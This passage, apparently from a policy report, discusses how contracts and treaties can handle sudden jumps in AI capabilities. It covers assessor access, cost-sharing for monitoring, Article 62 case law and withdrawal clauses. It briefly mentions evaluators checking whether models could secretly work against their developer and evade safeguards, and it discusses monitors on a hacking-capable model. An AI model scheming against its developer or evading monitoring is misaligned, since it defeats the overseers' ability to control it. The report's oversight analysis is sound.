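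OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it.

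Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

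None of these agreements, as described, gives a customer the right to ask a question. Most of the assessment work at OpenAI also concerns alignment and safeguards, so an assessor could fulfill its agreement without ever determining whether a model had crossed a hacking threshold. The results also go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in the month ending 16 March, and OpenAI had Astra less than five months later.

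The hospital group would do better to name an assessor in its own contract and have the developer agree to give it access. The assessor need only tell the hospitals yes or no, so the developer would have much less to redact than in a full report. The contract should name a replacement in case the assessor loses its access. Anthropic currently gives embedded evaluators access voluntarily, though Amodei wants legislation on them. If only the developer pays the assessor, the hospitals may reasonably worry about the assessor's independence.

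The contract can use separate triggers for safeguards and price. The developer must adopt stricter safeguards after a specified finding about the model's capabilities, and the parties renegotiate who pays if the cost of those safeguards rises. The developer then has to document its costs to get a higher price, and it can't avoid spending on safeguards by disputing the price.

### Notice and disclosure

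The party that learns of a triggering event should have to report it quickly, perhaps within two days. The International Chamber of Commerce's force majeure clause (ICC, 2020) is a useful model. Under it, a party that gives notice without delay is excused from its duties from the moment the event stops it from performing. If the notice is late, relief starts only when the other party receives it. A renegotiation clause could similarly let the developer share the cost of extra monitoring with the customer only from the day it reports the event to them.

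Notice should come with evidence, because the developer holds almost all of it. The assessor should get the raw test results, including failed runs and the setup used, together with the computing records behind any claim about cost. The hospitals need only a summary, and circulating details of a working attack among dozens of customers would be dangerous.

### The interim rule

The interim rule sets out what each party must do until they agree on new terms. For a duty to protect, the stricter safeguards should stay in place while the parties negotiate over money. If no safeguard works, the developer should switch off the functions that have become dangerous, and the hospitals should stop paying for them.

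OpenAI handles doubt the same way in its internal monitoring, but much faster. When a possible breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A contract will allow days instead of minutes, but it should also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the safeguard.

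The interim rule is also the default outcome in Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey's sense, so it affects the bargain the parties reach. If either the developer or the hospitals must pay the whole extra cost during the talks, the other side gains by dragging them out. Both sides have less to gain from delay if they split the cost provisionally and the final decision corrects that split back to the date of notice.

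### The talks, the deadline and the person who decides

The clause should limit the talks to what the capability change affects, such as the cost of safeguards, equivalent substitutes and the level of service. Talks easily spread to other terms. In Guasch's sample, 38% of renegotiations extended the contract and 62% reduced the company's investment obligations. The parties should also rule out any deal that weakens protection below an agreed minimum, because an attack may also harm people who have no part in the talks.

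Thirty days for talks and another thirty for a decision would be reasonable for a dispute about money. The ICC's model hardship clause sets no fixed deadline and requires only that the parties negotiate within a reasonable time. It applies when an event beyond a party's control, which it could not reasonably have been expected to take into account, makes performance excessively onerous. A developer whose own model had improved would probably fail that test, so the parties would have to substitute their own trigger. They also have to choose what happens if the talks fail:

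| Method | If talks fail | Effect on the hospitals' protection |
|---|---|---|
| ICC option 3A | The party claiming hardship may end the contract | The developer can leave |
| ICC option 3B | Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt or end the contract | It may continue on new terms |
| ICC option 3C | Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to end the contract | It continues until the ruling, then may stop |
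| Final-offer arbitration | The arbitrator must choose one side's proposal | It continues if both proposals have to include it |

Option 3A is the worst for the hospitals. They could later claim that the developer had no right to leave, but they would already have lost the protection. The threat of leaving might therefore be enough to make them pay almost anything to keep it. Option 3B is the most suitable of the ICC's three, provided the contract removes the arbitrator's power to end the protection while a working safeguard exists. Under 3B, though, a party that expects a compromise has a reason to start with an extreme demand.

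Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's figure, is meant to discourage extreme demands. Suppose the developer wants the hospitals to pay $2.7 million towards extra monitoring and the hospitals offer $0.6 million. If the arbitrator thinks $1.4 million is fair, the hospitals win because their figure is closer. The developer would have won by asking for $2 million. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, and they may settle before the hearing.

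The method is good for choosing a price but bad for choosing a safeguard, because the arbitrator can't combine the sensible parts of two proposals and may have to pick between one that is too weak and one that is too expensive. The assessor should first decide which safeguards are adequate, so that the arbitrator chooses only the price. For option 3B, the ICC suggests a less strict approach in which the judge or arbitrator invites proposals from both parties and uses them as a starting point.

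### A cost-sharing clause in numbers

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on inference for a hospital group. A capability jump makes new monitoring necessary, which adds 20%, or $2 million. This is similar to the overhead that OpenAI reported for monitoring Astra. The contract could say:

1. New monitoring starts within 24 hours if the developer says it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, or if the assessor finds that it has.
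2. In each contract year, the developer pays the first $0.5 million of the extra cost. The parties split the rest equally.
3. If the monitoring runs for 30 days at a rate above $2 million a year, either party may open talks about the excess.
4. The monitoring stays on during the talks, and the parties keep splitting the cost equally. The final decision applies from the date of notice.

For a full year at $2 million, the developer pays $0.5 million plus half of the remaining $1.5 million, which comes to $1.25 million. The hospitals pay $0.75 million.

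| Extra cost in the year | Developer pays | Hospitals pay | Talks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4m | $0.4m | $0 | No |
| $1m | $0.75m | $0.25m | No |
| $2m | $1.25m | $0.75m | No |
| $5m | $2.75m for now | $2.25m for now | Yes |

Having the developer pay the first $0.5 million keeps small increases from causing disputes. The equal split above that gives both sides a reason to make monitoring cheaper, but each gets only half the savings. If a $0.8 million engineering project would cut the year's cost from $2 million to $1 million, the developer would save only $0.5 million and might not do it. The contract could let the developer charge the hospitals half the price of such projects, so that it would pay $0.4 million to save $0.5 million.

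If the hospitals double their use of the model, inference will cost $20 million and monitoring at 20% of that will cost $4 million, which exceeds the dollar limit and opens talks even though the model has not changed. Setting the limits as percentages of inference costs avoids this. The developer would pay for monitoring up to 5%, and talks would open above 20%. The contract should also define how to measure the cost of monitoring, for example as the computing it uses multiplied by an agreed price, so that the developer can't add unrelated overheads to the bill.

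### A false alarm

Suppose the developer says it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and 25 days later the assessor finds that it hasn't. At $2 million a year, the monitoring has cost about $137,000. The developer covers the first $0.5 million, so the hospitals pay nothing extra, and 25 days is too short to open talks.

The hospitals may still have lost some work. Shortly before Astra's release, Axios reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop long-running agent tasks. The hospitals should get a price reduction for service they didn't receive, but no damages for an alarm raised in good faith, because the threat of damages would encourage the developer to wait until it was certain before raising one. The price reduction also discourages fake alarms by a developer that wants to use the hospitals' computing power for something else.

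The hospitals can also cause false alarms by demanding assessments they don't need. The contract could give them one assessment a year at the developer's expense and make them pay for any others that find nothing.

### A concealed jump

In a harder case, a developer learns from its own tests in March that the model has crossed the threshold and says nothing until an outside researcher finds out in September. Six months of monitoring would have cost $1 million. The developer saved $0.75 million, and the hospitals saved $0.25 million without knowing they were exposed.

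A rule that late notice forfeits cost sharing wouldn't deter this developer, because it ran no monitoring and has no costs to share. If the delay had a 50% chance of going undetected, concealment would be worthwhile unless the developer expected to pay more than $1.5 million on discovery. The parties can't just write in a large penalty, because American courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is unreasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, and English courts refuse one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A court is more likely to enforce a contract that removes the liability cap for concealment and fixes a sum that reflects what six months of exposure might cost the hospitals.

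The hospitals also need a way to find out when capabilities change. A developer that never runs the tests has nothing to report, so the contract should require tests at fixed intervals and after every major update. A senior employee should certify the results, and the hospitals should be able to call in the assessor if they are suspicious. If the assessor works under terms like Apollo's, the developer's refusal to confirm an employee's relevant statement could be enough to start the monitoring. Some refusals might be innocent, but the only harm then would be unnecessary monitoring.

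### A developer near insolvency

Suppose the monitoring cost jumps to $5 million a year and the developer has $300,000 left in the bank. Over 60 days of talks and arbitration, monitoring would cost about $820,000. The developer's provisional share would be about $660,000, because it has to pay the first $0.5 million of the year's cost. It couldn't pay that, and a judgment against it would be worth little. Because it has almost nothing to lose, it could also hold up the hospitals by threatening to close unless they pay for everything.

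The hospitals can prepare for this by having the developer put about $700,000 in a protected account at the start. The short deadline helps keep this sum small, because six months at the same rate would require about $1.5 million. The contract could also let the hospitals pay the developer's share directly and deduct it from later fees. That works only if they pay those fees monthly in arrears, and a bankruptcy court may restrict such deductions.

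Under American bankruptcy law, a court can let a failing company reject a burdensome contract. The hospitals would then have a claim for damages alongside the company's other unsecured creditors. A term that ends the contract because of the bankruptcy itself is generally unenforceable, so the contract should let the hospitals leave if the monitoring stops. The developer should also make the model shut down automatically if its monitor does. The hospitals would then have to use their backup, but they would not be running an unmonitored model that could break into their systems.

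## Treaties: changed circumstances, withdrawal and built-in adjustment

A hospital group can sue a developer that switches off a safeguard, but a government may have no court to turn to when a treaty partner stops complying, because international courts generally hear only disputes that both states have agreed to submit. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found in 2007 that only about half of international agreements have any provision for resolving disputes. Provisions for change therefore matter even more in an AI treaty than in a contract. If the treaty has none, a state that wants to leave after a capability jump has to rely on the general law of treaties, which can release it from its obligations but doesn't provide for new terms, as many domestic hardship rules do.

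### What Article 62 requires

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers changed circumstances. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, treats the article as largely a statement of customary law, which also applies to states outside the convention. It therefore matters little here that China joined the convention in 1997 and the United States never ratified it.

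Suppose two states agree in 2027 to cap every training run at 10^26 computing operations and to protect the weights of their best models from theft. In 2029 a new training method makes each operation ten times as effective. A state that wanted to leave would have to meet all of these requirements:

| Requirement | What the state would have to show |
|---|---|
| Circumstances that existed at signing have changed | The training methods behind the choice of cap are out of date |
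| The change is fundamental | It threatens something vital, such as national security |
| The parties did not foresee it | Neither government expected a gain like this one |
| The old circumstances were an essential basis of consent | Both agreed because they believed the cap would limit what models could do |
| The change radically transforms the duties still to be performed | Keeping the promises now means doing something essentially different |

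Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation it owes the other parties. This bar is narrower than the English contract rule on self-induced events. It would not apply if a state's own laboratory discovered the new method while respecting the cap.

Under the convention, a state that wants to leave a treaty must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects and they haven't settled the dispute within 12 months, either can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. The AI model in dispute may be obsolete before the conciliators report.

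### Iceland's fishing limits

In 1961 Britain accepted that Iceland had exclusive fishing rights within 12 nautical miles of its coast. In return, Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any extension and to let either side take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. In 1971 Iceland announced an extension, which it later set at 50 miles, and Britain went to court. Iceland refused to appear, writing that the 1961 agreement no longer applied because fishing fleets could now catch far more and Icelanders depended on fish for their living.

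The International Court of Justice (1973) decided by fourteen votes to one that it could hear a dispute about Iceland's fishing limits. It accepted that a fundamental change of circumstances can end a treaty, and noted the traditional view that such a change is one that imperils a state's existence or vital development. The court said the change must also make performance "essentially different from that originally undertaken". Iceland's duty to let the court hear the dispute remained in force because better trawlers had not changed what that duty required.

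The judges looked at how the change affected one particular duty. A jump in hacking ability could make it far harder to protect model weights, so a state would have some argument for escaping that duty. It would have almost none for escaping a duty to report incidents or admit inspectors. The cap is the hardest case because a state complies in the same way before and after a jump, by not starting a large training run, but gives up much more afterward. The state could reply that a cap that once kept it level with its rivals now leaves it exposed. That might well be a vital interest, but the court's test concerns what the state has to do, which is the same as before.

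Britain also disputed the facts, arguing that fewer ships were fishing off Iceland and that the total catch of bottom-dwelling fish had hardly changed since 1960. The court did not have to decide who was right. If a state cited a model's hacking scores as a change of circumstances, another party to the treaty could similarly reply that the number of successful attacks had not risen.

### The Danube dams

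In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build two linked systems of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. The project became deeply unpopular in Hungary, which suspended work in 1989 and then abandoned Nagymaros. Czechoslovakia had almost finished its part and began preparing to divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia dammed the river in October.

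The International Court of Justice held by eleven votes to four in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) that Hungary's notice of termination had not ended the 1977 treaty. Hungary had cited political upheaval, the project's declining profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The court answered that the political conditions of 1977 were not an essential basis of a treaty about electricity, flooding and shipping, and that lower profits did not radically transform the parties' duties. It also found that the environmental developments were not "completely unforeseen" and that three articles of the treaty already let the parties take account of them.

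This reasoning would count against a state that cited a capability jump. Any government that signs an AI treaty today knows that models sometimes improve in sudden steps. The state could argue, following the English approach in *The Sea Angel*, that it foresaw the kind of event but not its timing or size. But if a change must be completely unforeseen, general awareness that AI is improving might be enough to defeat the plea.

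The judgment also makes a treaty with a good review clause harder to escape under Article 62, because a court can tell the parties to use the clause. This helps only if the clause works. The court ordered Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, to negotiate in good faith, but it set no deadline. Slovakia returned to the court in 1998 to ask for a further judgment, saying Hungary was unwilling to carry out the first.

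Hungary also pleaded necessity, an emergency defence. The court explained that necessity can excuse a state's failure to perform a treaty but can't terminate the treaty, which lies dormant until the emergency ends. Suppose a state broke the compute cap to train a model that could defend its power grid against an imminent attack. Even if necessity excused the breach, the cap would apply again once the danger passed. But the state would still have the model, so the other parties would not regain the position they had bargained for.

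Courts do occasionally accept changed circumstances. In *Racke* (1998), the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia after the country had collapsed into war, a change that was easier to prove than most capability jumps would be.

### Leaving because of extraordinary events

Arms-control treaties often make withdrawal easier. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 indefinitely limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to describe the events, but it didn't have to persuade a court that they were unforeseen.

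The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left the following June. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks" (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Russia, the other party by then, had not caused that threat. A government could use a similar withdrawal clause in an AI treaty if the capability jump happened in a country that had never signed.

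The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, has a similar clause that requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that it needed only one more day. Finke notes that many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal.

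These clauses put most of the risk of a capability jump on the states that stay, which get only the notice period to prepare. An AI treaty could at least prevent North Korea's manoeuvre by requiring a state that suspends its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

An AI treaty could also keep some duties in force after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a withdrawal. According to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a state can invoke changed circumstances only in exceptional cases. An AI treaty could let a departing state train larger models but require it to keep protecting the weights of the models it already has. A state may reasonably leave a cap after a capability jump, but it has much less reason to stop protecting weights from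 theft.

### Loosening a limit, letting it expire or adjusting it

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 allowed states to relax a limit without withdrawing. Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan, which had walked out of the negotiations, did not accept it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose. Britain had already committed its new battleships to 14-inch guns, so it was left at a disadvantage for having relied on the lower limit.

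The treaty also had an escalator clause. If an outside power built ships above the limits, a party could exceed them too, after notifying the others and consulting them on how to keep the departure small. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan for assurances about the size of its new ships, and Japan refused. The three governments then invoked the clause and in June raised the limit to 45,000 tons, though the *Yamato*, which Japan was then building, displaced more than 60,000.

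OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals applies the same idea to a company. Both depend on knowing what the rival has done. Three naval powers badly underestimated a battleship that took about four years to build, and a training run inside an existing data centre is much easier to hide than a battleship.

A fixed term limits how long the parties have to live with a mistaken assumption. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years with one possible extension of up to five, and it has now expired. But Finke points out that under a fixed term, AI developers who expect no renewal can spend the final months preparing to race ahead.

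The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the most developed procedure for changing limits. Scientific panels report at least every four years, and the parties can then tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which applies only to states that ratify it.

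Under an AI treaty with the Montreal Protocol's rules, the parties could lower a compute cap by vote but would need ratification to regulate something new, such as the publication of model weights. They would also need a faster timetable. A proposed adjustment to the Protocol must reach the parties six months before they meet, and the decision normally takes effect six months after formal notice, so a new AI limit would normally take effect at least a year after it was proposed.

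### Finke's proposal for frontier AI

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, considers how an agreement to limit frontier AI should end. He imagines one between the NATO countries and China whose main limit is a cap on the computing power used in training. Some states with less but still significant AI capability stay outside it. Nobody can remotely shut down another party's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

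Finke judges the possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria. In order of importance, these are accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real level of risk), preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The main ratings are:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
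| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Preparedness covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to define how much is enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year first phase with the cap already in force, during which a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on them by the end of the phase, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party can leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary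 events.

The plan is weakest if the talks fail. A renegotiation clause should keep protection in place while the parties negotiate, but under this plan an extension also needs agreement. A state that wants the cap to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Finke suggests allowing the next phase to begin when only some of the signatories agree, which would help. A cap that continued by default until the parties agreed otherwise would help more, though fewer states might sign.

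### Why four months?

The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outside state that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. According to Finke, the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but the fastest actual build of a frontier data centre took about four months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began could therefore leave by the time the rival's centre opened.

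Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer. Finke also acknowledges that faster construction would undermine the calculation.

A jump from better algorithms undermines it in a different way, because the rival doesn't need to build anything. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and an outside state's existing data centre can manage 2 × 10^25. Its researchers then find a training method that makes each operation ten times as effective. The state can now train a model equivalent to one that would previously have taken 2 × 10^26 operations, twice what the signatories can reach.

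If a rival trains a model in two months and the signatories learn of it only on its release, a signatory that gives four months' notice that day is free to leave in month 6. If it also needs two months to train a comparable model, it catches up in month 8, six months after the rival. Without a notice period, it would have caught up in month 4. Part of the delay would remain even if states could leave overnight, because satellites can spot a construction site but not a better algorithm.

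If any party can leave with only a week's notice, the others have to plan for a race starting that soon, which makes them more likely to prepare for one secretly. Four months' notice seems defensible as protection for the remaining parties, but it was chosen to protect against outsiders, and it doesn't do that.

The best response also depends on who has the new method. If everyone has it, signatories training at the cap still get five times as much effective computing as the outsider, so they have no competitive reason to leave. But their models have become more dangerous, and the cap no longer limits capability as intended. To restore the old limit on capability, the parties would have to cut the cap tenfold, to 10^25, and inspectors would then have to watch many smaller data centres. If the outsider keeps the method secret, a lower cap would only widen its lead. An escalator clause would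 be more useful in that case because it could let the signatories respond quickly without dissolving the agreement.

Gradual progress causes the same problem more slowly. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, efficiency would rise by about 44% during the notice period and 243-fold (3^5) over the whole five-year phase if the cap stayed unchanged. Finke accepts that a compute cap alone won't pause AI development. The new organisation should therefore be able to propose a lower cap during those five years, and conditions for raising it.

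### The talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. President Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

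Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November Trump announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

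The most specific understanding is about weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

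As of late November, none of the published wording addressed what should happen if capabilities changed. The closest was a Chinese foreign ministry statement, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, that AI is "continuously developing" and that countries can seek consensus "in light of the latest situation". But the ministry was commenting on Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". The two governments have not announced any limit on capabilities, so neither has anything to be excused from yet.

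The two governments may also find it hard to agree on the assumptions behind a limit. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, while Trump said in September that the lead was at least a year and perhaps 18 months. If a future treaty relied on a particular gap without recording it, a state that later pleaded changed circumstances would struggle to prove what both sides had assumed. The incident channel could be useful before then if the governments agreed to use it to report a model that crosses a stated threshold, even when nothing has gone wrong.
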